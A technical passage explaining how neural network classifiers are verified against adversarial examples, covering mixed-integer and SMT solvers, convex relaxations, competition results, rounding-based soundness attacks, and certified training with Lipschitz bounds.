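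To rule out a false failure like this, the solver has to try a = 0 and a = 1 separately, and each unstable neuron can double the number of cases. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives MIPVerify's complexity as exponential in the number of unstable ReLUs. Tight bounds help by making more neurons stable and by making the linear program approximate the remaining unstable ones more closely.

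Tjeng and colleagues compute the bounds in stages. Interval arithmetic, which adds up the smallest and largest possible contributions to each neuron, is fast but loose. They solve linear programs for tighter bounds only where interval arithmetic leaves the sign of z undecided. On an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, they switched off one improvement at a time and measured the average time per image at an l-infinity radius of 0.1:

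| Version of MIPVerify | Seconds per image |
|---|---|
| All improvements | 3.5 |
| Linear programs for every neuron, without interval arithmetic first | 7.8 |
| Bounds computed over all possible images, not just the ball | 58 |
| Symmetric bounds (−M and M, with M the larger of −l and u) | 4,598 |

With all improvements, the solver settled at least half the images without branching. The 2019 survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* also attributes MIPVerify's advantage over its predecessor NSVerify to precomputed bounds. NSVerify needed a preset constant instead.

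The total number of ReLUs is a poor predictor of verification time. One MNIST network in the same study had 48,064 ReLUs, of which only 312 were unstable on average, and verification took 46 seconds per image. Another had just 500 ReLUs, but 298 of them were unstable, and verification took 312 seconds. The verifier also ruled out about seven of the nine wrong labels in advance on the larger network, but none on the smaller one. Training makes a large difference too. Two networks with the same 4,804-ReLU architecture took 3.5 seconds and 136 seconds, and the faster one was trained with a method designed to make proofs easier.

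### SMT solving and branch and bound

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine a search over true-or-false choices with a procedure that checks arithmetic. Katz and colleagues built Reluplex on this idea in 2017. It extends the simplex method for linear programs by temporarily allowing violations of ReLU constraints and then repairing them. It splits a ReLU into its two states only when repairs keep failing. Marabou is the successor to Reluplex.

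To check the two-ReLU classifier at radius 2.5, an SMT solver assumes that a failure exists and looks for a contradiction. If the first ReLU is off, the score is 6, which is too high for a failure, so the first ReLU must be on. If the second is off, x is at most 1 and the score is at least 2, so the second must be on too. The score is then 3 − x, which is at least 0.5 within the ball. Every case contradicts the assumption, so the ball contains no failure. In larger problems, the solver records which combinations of choices led to a contradiction so that it never explores them again. NeuralSAT, a recent verifier, works this way.

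Branch and bound starts from a quick-to-compute lower bound on the score over the whole ball. If the bound is positive, the ball is safe. Otherwise, unless it has found a real failure, the verifier splits the problem in two and bounds each part separately. At radius 2.5, the relaxed constraints give the two-ReLU classifier a bound of −1, which is inconclusive. Splitting on the first ReLU gives a bound of 6 where it is off and 0.5 where it is on. Both are positive, so these two subproblems complete the proof. Without splitting, the same relaxation proves safety only for radii below 2.

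The alpha-beta-CROWN verifier combines branch and bound with fast linear relaxations that run on a graphics processor. According to its developers' description in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), it tunes the slopes of these relaxations by gradient ascent and builds each split into the bound. For smaller networks, it also uses mixed-integer programming. The two approaches are related, since a mixed-integer solver also branches and bounds, solving a linear program at every step. Some verifiers split the range of the inputs instead of the ReLUs, which works well when there are only a few inputs.

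### Minimising the distance or testing radii

A mixed-integer program that encodes the network as before can also minimise the distance directly, which gives an exact solution to the minimum-norm problem that attacks solve approximately. Tjeng and colleagues show that the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms need no extra integer variables. On small MNIST networks, MIPVerify found exact l-infinity distances to a chosen wrong label 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex.

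Direct minimisation gives the distance itself, but without a fixed radius, the bounds on each neuron have to cover every input that might be the nearest failure. Running an attack first gives an upper bound on the distance, so the neuron bounds only need to hold for inputs within that distance.

The alternative is to ask the verifier, at each of several radii, whether a failure exists within that radius. This works with any verifier, even one that cannot minimise distance. Bosman, Berger and colleagues chose it for this flexibility in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, although they note that MarabouOpt, a version of Marabou that minimises directly, solves more instances than MIPVerify on some benchmarks. A single radius is enough to compute a robustness score for a whole test set. For one MNIST network, Tjeng and colleagues found that exactly 4.38% of test images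 had a failure within a distance of 0.1, while a strong attack had found failures for 4.11%.

### Searching several radii in parallel

Ordinary binary search needs each answer before it can choose the next radius, but some queries take seconds and others never finish. Bosman and colleagues therefore use k-binary search, which divides the range into k + 1 parts and tests the k radii between them at the same time.

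Suppose the verifier is checking radii 0.1 and 0.2. If it proves 0.2 safe, then 0.1 is also safe, and the search can stop the query at 0.1. If it finds a failure within 0.1, the larger ball contains the same failure, so the search can stop the query at 0.2. If the query at 0.1 doesn't finish, a failure found at 0.2 still narrows the range of possible distances.

Bosman and colleagues tested this on 12 conventionally trained MNIST networks, with 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399 and a limit of one CPU-hour per query. All values of k gave the same lower bounds, but the costs per image differed considerably:

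| Queries at once (k) | Average number of queries | CPU time (s) | Elapsed time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 10,162 | 9,781 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 12,750 | 6,717 |
| 4 | 18.3 | 19,582 | 5,574 |
| 8 | 28.5 | 27,234 | 4,433 |
| 16 | 22.5 | 15,657 | 5,878 |

Eight parallel queries cut the waiting time by more than half but used almost three times as much computation. With more than eight, the queries had too little memory to share. Even the setting that used the least computation took nearly three CPU-hours per image, on networks that are small by modern standards.

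### What a time-out leaves behind

Suppose a verifier proves radius 0.003 safe, times out at 0.005, 0.007 and 0.009, and finds a failure at 0.011. The distance lies between 0.003 and 0.011, a gap ratio of about 3.7. Bosman and colleagues report the lower end, which is valid no matter how many queries time out. Even without time-outs, the distance is known only to within the interval between two tested radii. Steps of 0.002 give a gap ratio of 1.67 between 0.003 and 0.005 but only 1.02 between 0.099 and 0.101, so an evenly spaced grid gives the largest gap ratios for the most fragile inputs.

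About 3% of the 107,495 queries in the comparison of k values ran out of time, and nearly 6% ran out of memory. Most of these failures had little effect on the final interval, because queries at neighbouring radii narrowed it. With k = 2, unresolved queries widened the interval for only 61 of 2,301 image-network pairs. Complete verification works less well on larger networks. Bosman and colleagues found that it took too much computation to give dependable distances for some CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks.

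Time-outs can also leave open which of two networks is more robust. Ladner and colleagues describe two CIFAR-10 networks that alpha-beta-CROWN tested at an l-infinity radius of 2/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It proved 66.0% of images safe on the standard network and timed out on 6.6%. On a wider version, it proved 60.3% safe and timed out on 14.3%. If all the unresolved images were safe, the totals would be 72.6% and 74.6%, so the wider network may be more robust.

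### What NP-completeness says about the cost

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking linear properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Marro and Lombardi showed the same for the narrower problem of deciding whether an input has an adversarial example within a given radius. Their proof turns a logical formula into a ReLU network, so that finding an adversarial example amounts to finding values that make the formula true. A fast method for finding adversarial examples in every ReLU network would therefore also solve every NP problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

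Running the classifier once confirms an adversarial example, but proving that none exists is coNP-complete. Unless NP = coNP, some robust inputs have no short proof of robustness. A verified lower bound at the exact distance can therefore be far harder to check than an upper bound from an attack.

These statements concern the worst case. Marro and Lombardi chose the networks in their proof without regard to how likely such networks are in practice, and they say that average-case results would need assumptions about the training data. The theorem therefore does not establish whether a particular trained network is hard to verify. It also does not rule out fast methods that prove radii smaller than the true distance.

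VNN-COMP, an annual competition between verifiers, includes networks of the kind used in the proof. One benchmark encodes 100 random logical formulas, with up to 100 variables each, as ReLU networks. In 2026, four verifiers solved all of them. On a benchmark drawn from six image classifiers trained for provable robustness, the best verifier solved 38 of 60 instances. The benchmark's designer had deliberately included many instances on which alpha-beta-CROWN took more than 100 seconds or timed out.

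### The networks that complete verifiers handle now

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, record eight teams and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 13 verifiers and 30 benchmarks. Alpha-beta-CROWN came first and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94%. Its results on individual benchmarks vary widely:

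| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Solved by alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 61.5% |
| Binarized traffic-sign networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 80% (failures only) |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 80% |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 88.5% |
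| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 100% |

Some properties of the collision-avoidance networks originally took days to check, and some checks never finished. Several verifiers now settle all 186 instances, with a time limit of about two minutes per instance.

The results on VGG-16 are less impressive than its 138 million parameters suggest, because the benchmark has only 18 instances and some of them change only one pixel. Small vision transformers, with less than a thousandth as many parameters, are much harder to verify, even at a radius of 1/255. The transformer and CIFAR-100 benchmarks exclude images that a simple relaxation could verify, so verifiers would probably solve a larger share of a random sample. On the traffic-sign networks, alpha-beta-CROWN found 36 failures, but no verifier proved any instance safe.

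All these results are for a yes-or-no question at one radius. Finding a distance requires answering several such questions at different radii. The questions at radii closest to the true distance are probably the hardest, since a quick proof often succeeds at much smaller radii and a quick attack often succeeds at much larger ones.

### How rounding can make a proof false

Verifiers prove statements about a network that computes with exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds after every operation. In single precision, 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>24</sup> is 0, because 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 rounds back to 2<sup>24</sup>. In double precision the result is 1. The result can also depend on the order of operations, which parallel hardware can change from one run to the next.

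Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) turned these differences into an attack in *No Soundness in the Real World*. They built networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but misbehave in a chosen deployment environment. A sum like the one above can detect the precision or the order of operations, and later layers can use its output to change the classifier's answers. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic does not help, because it would still be checking a different function from the deployed one.

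They also describe two related attacks from 2021. Zombori and colleagues exploited rounding errors inside the mixed-integer solver, so the proof could be wrong even for the exact network. Jia and Rinard exploited a difference in numerical precision between the verifier and the deployed network.

These attacks use deliberate constructions or searches, and rounding should matter much less for an ordinary network on most inputs. But a search for the exact distance ends at radii where the smallest margin in the ball is nearly zero, so even a tiny rounding error can change the label there. A verifier can allow for ordinary rounding by proving that the margin stays above a small positive number instead of zero. This gives a slightly smaller radius but does not stop a hidden detector, which can change the scores by any amount.

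Szász and colleagues argue that verification should target the deployed network, including its precision and order of operations. They also point to fixed-point arithmetic, whose bounded rounding error makes sound verification of the deployed network possible.

### Bugs in verifiers

Verifiers are large programs and sometimes give wrong answers. VNN-COMP 2026 penalised 94 answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum, 10 from ACT and one from alpha-beta-CROWN. The newcomer Agate had 955, which its developer attributes partly to a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples. Such a counterexample is a false alarm and does not create a false lower bound.

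False proofs are harder to detect. For most instances nobody knows the right answer, so the organisers reject a proof only when another verifier produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, ACT reported all 200 instances safe, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved 123. ACT received no penalty, but that is weak evidence that all 200 proofs are correct, because the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all images with known adversarial examples. They warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

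Benchmarks with known answers are a better test. The one built from logical formulas contains 50 safe and 50 unsafe instances. Another, SoundnessBench, includes counterexamples that are hard for ordinary attacks to find, and alpha-beta-CROWN received its one penalty on it. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, finished second overall without a penalty.

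Rounding also complicates the checking of counterexamples. Since 2026, the organisers have run each counterexample through a fixed reference implementation. If the resulting output misses the failure condition by no more than 0.0001, the verifier that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another verifier's proof.

Attacks can check individual bounds with little compute. If an attack finds an input closer than the verified lower bound on which the deployed classifier fails, the bound is false for that classifier, whether the cause is a bug or rounding. Failing to find such an input is only weak evidence that the bound is true. A stronger remedy, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to require verifiers to output a proof of each safe verdict. A separate, much simpler program could then check the proof without relying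 on the verifier's code.

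## How relaxed verification proves lower bounds

Relaxed verification avoids the long search of a complete verifier by replacing the network with a relaxation, a simpler problem that includes all the network's behaviours and some that the network does not have. Any property proved for every behaviour of the relaxation therefore also holds for the network.

### Minimising the margin over a larger set

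Let S<sub>r</sub> be the set of all combinations of input and neuron values that the network can produce when the input is within distance r of x. A relaxation is a larger set R<sub>r</sub> that contains S<sub>r</sub> and is easier to minimise over. If m is the margin, then

$$\min_{R_r} m\ \le\ \min_{S_r} m.$$

If the left side is positive, the ball contains no failure and r is a verified lower bound. Otherwise, the test is inconclusive, because the minimum may lie at a combination of values the network never produces. Bisecting over r then gives the largest radius the relaxation can prove.

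A classifier with one input is enough to compare the main relaxations. Write relu(z) for max(z, 0), and let the score be

$$f(x)=1+2\,\mathrm{relu}(x)+2\,\mathrm{relu}(-x)-3\,\mathrm{relu}(x),$$

with the classifier right while the score is positive. The score is 1 − x for positive x and 1 − 2x for negative x, so the distance to failure from x = 0 is 1. Call the three hidden units h<sub>1</sub>, h<sub>2</sub> and h<sub>3</sub>, in the order they appear. In the network, h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>3</sub> are always equal, but a verifier that relaxes each unit separately loses this fact.

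### Interval bounds

The cheapest relaxation gives every neuron a range and lets it take any value in that range, whatever the other neurons do. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe the calculation. If the values entering a linear layer lie within half-widths w of the centres c, the values leaving it lie within half-widths w′ of the centres c′, where

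$$c'=Wc+b,\qquad w'=|W|\,w,$$

and |W| is the weight matrix with all minus signs removed. For a ReLU layer, the verifier applies the ReLU to both ends of each range. The whole calculation costs about as much as two forward passes.

In the example, x lies between −r and r, so each hidden unit ranges from 0 to r. The smallest score these ranges allow is 1 + 0 + 0 − 3r, which is positive for every r below 1/3. Interval bounds therefore prove a radius of 1/3, a third of the true distance. No input reaches this minimum, because it needs h<sub>3</sub> = r, which happens only at x = r, and h<sub>1</sub> = 0, which happens only when x is zero or negative.

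Gowal and colleagues avoid some of this looseness in the last layer by subtracting the scores before bounding them. Suppose the true label's score is h, a wrong label's score is h − 1, and h lies between 0 and 2. The margin is always 1. Bounding the two scores separately would allow 0 for the true label and 1 for the wrong one, a margin of −1. Bounding their difference gives the correct margin of 1.

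### Linear bound propagation

Intervals discard all information about how a neuron depends on the input. Linear bound propagation keeps some of it by placing each ReLU between two straight lines. For an unstable neuron, whose input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0,

$$a z\ \le\ \mathrm{relu}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l},\qquad 0\le a\le 1.$$

The verifier starts from the margin and works backwards through the network. It replaces a neuron by its lower line where the neuron's coefficient is positive and by its upper line where the coefficient is negative. At the input layer, the result is a linear function A·x′ + B that never exceeds the margin in the ball. Its minimum over the ball is A·x + B − r‖A‖<sub>*</sub>, by the same dual-norm argument as for a linear classifier. A and B depend on r, because a larger ball changes l and u for every neuron, so there is no simple formula for the largest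 provable radius and the verifier has to find it by bisection.

In the example, l = −r and u = r for all three units. With lower slopes a<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>2</sub> for h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub>, and the upper line for h<sub>3</sub>, the bound is

$$f(x)\ \ge\ 1-1.5\,r+(2a_1-2a_2-1.5)\,x.$$

Fast-Lin gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, here 1/2. The coefficient of x is then −1.5, the minimum is 1 − 3r, and the proven radius is 1/3, no better than with intervals. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* introduced CROWN, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU by setting a = 1 if u is at least as large as −l and a = 0 otherwise. Here both units get a slope of 1, so the proven radius is again 1/3. Alpha-CROWN tunes the slopes by gradient ascent. With a<sub>1</sub> = 0.75 and a<sub>2</sub> = 0, the coefficient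 of x vanishes, the minimum rises to 1 − 1.5r, and the proven radius doubles to 2/3.

CROWN's rule does help on larger networks. On an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons and a CIFAR-10 network with seven, it proved radii 19% to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's in roughly twice the time. For m layers of n neurons, the running time grows as m²n³. The m² arises because the verifier needs l and u for every layer, and each layer requires its own backward pass through all the earlier ones. A network with more than 10,000 neurons took about a minute on one processor core. CROWN also handles smooth activation functions such as tanh, using tangents and chords as the bounding lines.

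### The triangle linear program

A linear program can impose several lower lines at once instead of choosing a single slope:

$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

These constraints enclose a triangle in the (z, h) plane. The mixed-integer encoding gives the same region when its binary variables can take any value between 0 and 1.

In the example, 2h<sub>1</sub> + 2h<sub>2</sub> is at least 2|x|, and h<sub>3</sub> is at most (x + r)/2. The score is therefore at least 1 + 2|x| − 1.5(x + r). The minimum of this bound is 1 − 1.5r, at x = 0, so the triangle relaxation proves a radius of 2/3. This minimum is false because it uses h<sub>3</sub> = r/2 at x = 0, where the real value of h<sub>3</sub> is 0.

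The tightest version of this method also uses linear programs to find l and u, solving two for every neuron, layer by layer, before it bounds the margin for each wrong label. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* did this on a 1,000-node cluster, in experiments that took more than 22 CPU-years. Most verifiers find l and u with faster methods, which give looser bounds.

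### Semidefinite relaxations

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, start from a different description of the ReLU. The equation h = relu(z) holds exactly when

$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\,(h-z)=0.$$

The last condition contains products of variables, which a linear program cannot handle. The method therefore collects the number 1, the inputs x and the hidden values h in one vector v and introduces a matrix P whose entries stand for the products of all pairs. For a real state of the network, P equals vvᵀ, which has rank one. The relaxation drops the rank condition and only requires P to be positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. For one hidden layer without biases, inputs between l and u, and a margin c<sub>0</sub> + c·h, the problem is

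$$\begin{aligned}\min_P\quad & c_0+c^\top P_h\\ \text{subject to}\quad & P_h\ge 0,\quad P_h\ge WP_x,\quad \mathrm{diag}(P_{hh})=\mathrm{diag}(WP_{xh}),\\ & \mathrm{diag}(P_{xx})\le (l+u)\odot P_x-l\odot u,\quad P_1=1,\quad P\succeq 0.\end{aligned}$$

The subscripts name the blocks of P, and ⊙ multiplies vectors coordinate by coordinate. The constraint on P<sub>xx</sub> is l ≤ x ≤ u rewritten as (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0.

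In this relaxation, a ReLU with input z can output up to (z + √q)/2, where q is the value P assigns to z². In the network q equals z², but in the relaxation it can be larger. For a single neuron with bounds −1 and 3, q can be as large as 3 at z = 0, which allows an output of 0.87, while the triangle allows only 0.75. When the bounds are symmetric, the two limits are equal, so the semidefinite relaxation also proves a lower bound of 2/3 in the running example.

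The advantage appears when several units share several inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate this with the sum relu(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>) + relu(x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>), whose true maximum is 2 when both inputs are between −1 and 1. The triangle relaxation bounds each unit on its own and allows a sum of 3. In the semidefinite relaxation, the values of q for the two units add up to at most 4, because (x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>)² + (x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>)² = 2x<sub>1</sub>² + 2x<sub>2</sub>². The two units therefore cannot both reach their maximum, and the sum is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

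For networks with random weights, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the gap between the two relaxations grows with the square root of the dimension. They also obtain meaningful guarantees for an adversarially trained MNIST network at an l-infinity radius of 0.1, whereas earlier relaxations had managed only small radii, such as 0.05, for networks of this kind. But the time needed to solve the semidefinite relaxation grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons. In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) consider even the best semidefinite solvers too computationally demanding above about 10,000 neurons.

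### Why relaxing neurons one at a time has a limit

The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u, so a method that relaxes each neuron separately with a convex set cannot prove a larger radius than the triangle linear program with the tightest possible l and u. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* calls this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It applies to intervals, Fast-Lin, CROWN and alpha-CROWN, but not to the semidefinite relaxation, which handles neurons jointly.

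Verifiers that use Lagrangian duality are also subject to the limit, even though they keep the exact activation function. They let a shared value differ between parts of the network and add a penalty proportional to the difference. Every choice of penalty weights gives a valid lower bound, and the verifier looks for the weights that give the highest one. The paper proves that the best bound exactly equals the one from the tightest neuron-by-neuron relaxation. This holds for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, among other activation functions.

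The example shows why exact ReLUs do not help here. We give h<sub>3</sub> its own copy z<sub>3</sub> of the input, which may differ from x, and add 1.5(z<sub>3</sub> − x) to the objective, where 1.5 is the multiplier. The unit then contributes −3relu(z<sub>3</sub>) + 1.5z<sub>3</sub>, which has the same minimum, −1.5r, at z<sub>3</sub> = r and z<sub>3</sub> = −r. An equal mixture of these two points has an average input of 0 and an average output of r/2, the same false point that limited the triangle relaxation. Because the added term is linear, its average over the mixture equals its value at the average input, so it does not rule the mixture out. With the best multipliers for the other units, the bound is again 1 − 1.5r.

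The loss on real networks can be much larger than in this example, because loose bounds in early layers loosen the bounds in every later layer. On MNIST networks without certified training, the paper found attack distances 1.5 to 5 times as large as the radii that even the tightest linear program could prove.

### Joint constraints, cuts and branching

To get past the barrier, a verifier must use information about more than one neuron at a time or work on a smaller region with fewer unstable neurons. In the example, relaxing h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>3</sub> together preserves their equality. The score becomes 1 + 2h<sub>2</sub> − h<sub>3</sub>, and its minimum over the relaxation is 1 − r, so the proven radius is 1, which is the true distance.

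A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that every real state of the network satisfies but some false states violate. Adding h<sub>3</sub> ≤ h<sub>1</sub> to the triangle relaxation is enough here, since it rules out the state with h<sub>1</sub> = 0 and h<sub>3</sub> = r/2. Branching, which complete verifiers use, also works. The score is exactly 1 − x for x ≥ 0 and 1 − 2x for x ≤ 0, so one split removes the relaxation.

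On a larger network, it is hard to choose which neurons to combine or split. A thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs, and useful constraints may involve more than two neurons. The verifiers GCP-CROWN and BICCOS use a mixed-integer solver to find cuts and combine them with branching. Another approach, which Anderson and colleagues proposed in 2018, relaxes a ReLU together with the linear layer before it, so the constraints retain how the neuron's input depends on the previous layer.

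### Tighter linear bounds for l2

Standard bound propagation builds its lines for a box, in which each coordinate varies independently. This suits the l-infinity norm, whose balls are boxes. An l2 ball of radius ρ fits inside a box with sides of length 2ρ, but in n dimensions the corners of that box are √n·ρ from the centre. Lines that hold over the whole box can therefore be much too loose for the ball.

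Chiu and colleagues keep the slopes of these lines and improve their constant term. For one layer of n ReLUs with output weights c and an l2 ball of radius ρ around zero, both methods use a bound of the form

$$c\cdot\mathrm{relu}(x)\ \ge\ g\cdot x+h.$$

Ordinary bound propagation uses the constant h = −ρ‖min(g, 0)‖<sub>1</sub>, while SDP-CROWN uses h = −ρ‖min(g, 0)‖<sub>2</sub>. The l1 norm can be up to √n times the l2 norm, so the constant can improve by up to that factor. Chiu and colleagues derive the new constant from a semidefinite relaxation and prove that it is the best possible for the given slopes. For other centres and deeper networks, the method adds one parameter per layer, which the verifier tunes along with the slopes. There is no proven improvement factor for these cases, but the constants were consistently better in experiments.

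For −relu(x<sub>1</sub>) − relu(x<sub>2</sub>) on the unit disc, both slopes in g are −1/2, so the minimum of g·x over the disc is −0.707. Adding the ordinary constant, −1, gives a lower bound of −1.707, while adding the new constant, −0.707, gives −1.414. The new bound is exact because it equals the true minimum, −√2.

Chiu and colleagues compared verifiers on 200 images per network. They tested a small MNIST network at an l2 radius of 1.0 and a CIFAR-10 network with 65,000 neurons at a radius of 8/255. The results below give the share of images each verifier proved safe and the average time per image.

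| Verifier | Small MNIST network | Large CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-CROWN | 1.5% (1.2 s) | 2.5% (47 s) |
| Triangle linear program | 9% (75 s) | too slow |
| Beta-CROWN (branching) | 36% (302 s) | 5% (289 s) |
| GCP-CROWN (branching and cuts) | 41% (173 s) | 6% (286 s) |
| SDP-CROWN | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 63.5% (73 s) |
| Full semidefinite program | 53% (0.3 h) | too slow |
| Not broken by an attack | 54% | 72.5% |

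On the small network, branching and cuts recover much of what alpha-CROWN loses, and the full semidefinite program settles nearly every image. On the large network, branching barely helps, probably because there are too many unstable neurons to split in the time available.

These networks are unusually easy to verify in l2, because Chiu and colleagues retrained all of them to limit how much the layers can amplify a change. Even the old technique of multiplying the layers' maximum amplification factors proved 47.5% of the CIFAR-10 images safe, far more than branching did. SDP-CROWN's advantage over that technique is therefore better evidence of its strength than its advantage over alpha-CROWN. These results don't show how well SDP-CROWN would work on an ordinary network.

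### How certified training makes proofs easier

The running example is hard to verify mainly because of how its weights represent the score. Combining the two copies of relu(x) gives

$$f(x)=1-\mathrm{relu}(x)+2\,\mathrm{relu}(-x),$$

which is the same function. Intervals now give a minimum of 1 − r and prove the true distance of 1. Two networks can therefore make identical predictions and have identical distances to failure while their verified lower bounds differ by a factor of three.

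Certified training looks for weights that suit the relaxation. Gowal and colleagues use intervals to compute the worst scores the relaxation allows within radius ε, with the true label at its lowest and every other label at its highest. They then minimise

$$L=\kappa\,\ell(\text{actual scores},y)+(1-\kappa)\,\ell(\text{worst scores},y),$$

where ℓ is the usual classification loss. Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training. It then gradually lowers κ to 1/2 and raises ε to its target, because imposing the full requirement at once makes training unstable. Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues (2019), in *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, add a penalty on the width of the intervals in hidden layers and report comparable or better results in fewer iterations.

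Intervals are very loose on an ordinary network but can be tight on one trained this way. For one such MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues used intervals alone to prove that at most 8.21% of test images were misclassified or had a failure within radius 0.3. A mixed-integer solver lowered this bound only to 8.05%. The gap was larger on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, where intervals gave 55.88% and the solver gave 49.98%.

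Training with intervals usually produces better networks than training with tighter relaxations. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites two explanations from earlier work. Tighter relaxations make the loss less continuous and harder to optimise, and training with intervals, unlike the alternatives, makes the bounds tighter as they pass through the network. Training with intervals is also fast. In Gowal and colleagues' tests on a small MNIST network, a pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with intervals and two minutes with an earlier method based on linear programming.

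A network trained with one relaxation may also be easy to verify with another. Raghunathan and colleagues found that their semidefinite program gave tighter guarantees on such networks than the relaxation used to train them.

### The cost in accuracy

Making the intervals narrow restricts what the network can learn. The formula w′ = |W|w doesn't account for cancellation between positive and negative weights, so a network that relies on it has wide intervals even if its output barely changes. Interval training pushes the network away from such weights, including ones that would have improved its predictions. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, the clean error rose from 48.84% with ordinary training to 84.04% with interval training at a radius of just 1/255. Training on adversarial examples raised it only to 51.52%, but they could not verify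 that network.

Newer methods combine the two kinds of training by minimising

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{interval}},$$

where L<sub>attack</sub> is the loss on adversarial examples. This mixture is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value proves nothing by itself, and a verifier has to check the finished network. Another method, SABR, computes intervals only over a small box near an adversarial example. Melis and colleagues replace the attack loss with one that compares the network's predictions on adversarial examples to those of an adversarially trained teacher on the original images. They varied α between 0.05 and 0.0005 on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. Lower values improved both clean and attacked accuracy. Certified accuracy also improved at first but fell sharply once α became too small.

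The loss of accuracy remains large at larger radii. On CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 8/255, the teacher classifies 73.55% of clean images correctly, while the certified student, which has the same architecture, classifies only 53.69% correctly. Under attack, the teacher still classifies 41.99% of images correctly, but a complete verifier could not prove any of the first ten images safe in 1,000 seconds each. The student's accuracy under attack is 36.69% and its certified accuracy is 35.84%, so fewer than 1% of images remain undecided. The student's bracket is much narrower at this radius, which makes an input's distance to failure more certain but not necessarily larger, and the student withstands the attack on fewer images than the teacher.

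## Lower bounds for classifiers too large to verify

On a large network, a complete verifier may time out at every radius worth testing, and a relaxation may prove only a radius close to zero. Researchers then have to compromise to get a useful lower bound. They can build a network whose scores cannot change faster than a known rate, which keeps the bound provable but lowers accuracy. They can average a network's answers over random noise added to the input, but the bound then applies to the averaged classifier and has a small chance of being false. Or they can keep the network unchanged and use sampling to estimate what a verifier would prove, but the result is then only as reliable as the estimate.

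### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

Write s(x) for the vector of scores at x. A network is L-Lipschitz in l2 if changing the input by δ never changes this vector by more than L‖δ‖<sub>2</sub>. Let m<sub>j</sub>(x) be the true label's score minus the score of a wrong label j. This margin is the dot product of s(x) with a vector that has 1 in the true label's position, −1 in j's position and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so

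$$m_j(x+\delta)\ \ge\ m_j(x)-\sqrt2\,\|s(x+\delta)-s(x)\|_2\ \ge\ m_j(x)-\sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|_2.$$

If m(x) is the smallest of these margins and is positive, no wrong label can catch up until the change reaches a size of m(x)/(√2 L). Therefore

$$d(x,y)\ \ge\ \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

With L = 1 and a margin of 0.7, the lower bound is 0.495. Once L is known, computing the bound takes a single forward pass. *LiST* (2026) credits the use of Lipschitz constants for such bounds to Tsuzuku and colleagues (2018). *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) divides each margin by K, an upper bound on that margin's own Lipschitz constant. That constant is at most √2 L and can be smaller, so dividing by K can give a larger lower bound.

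Finding a small L is the hard part. Multiplying the layers' constants always gives a valid L, but on an ordinary network that L is usually far too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Together they leave the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but the product of their separate constants is 4. Ten such pairs still have a true constant of 1, but the product is over a million.

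Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they preserve the length of every vector, so each one, and any product of them, has a constant of exactly 1. Hu and colleagues build their LipNeXt networks from orthogonal matrices and other operations with a constant of 1. The networks take the absolute value of some coordinates instead of using a ReLU, and shift some features to neighbouring pixels instead of using a convolution. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution preserves distances only if it is a shift of this kind, with or without a change of sign.

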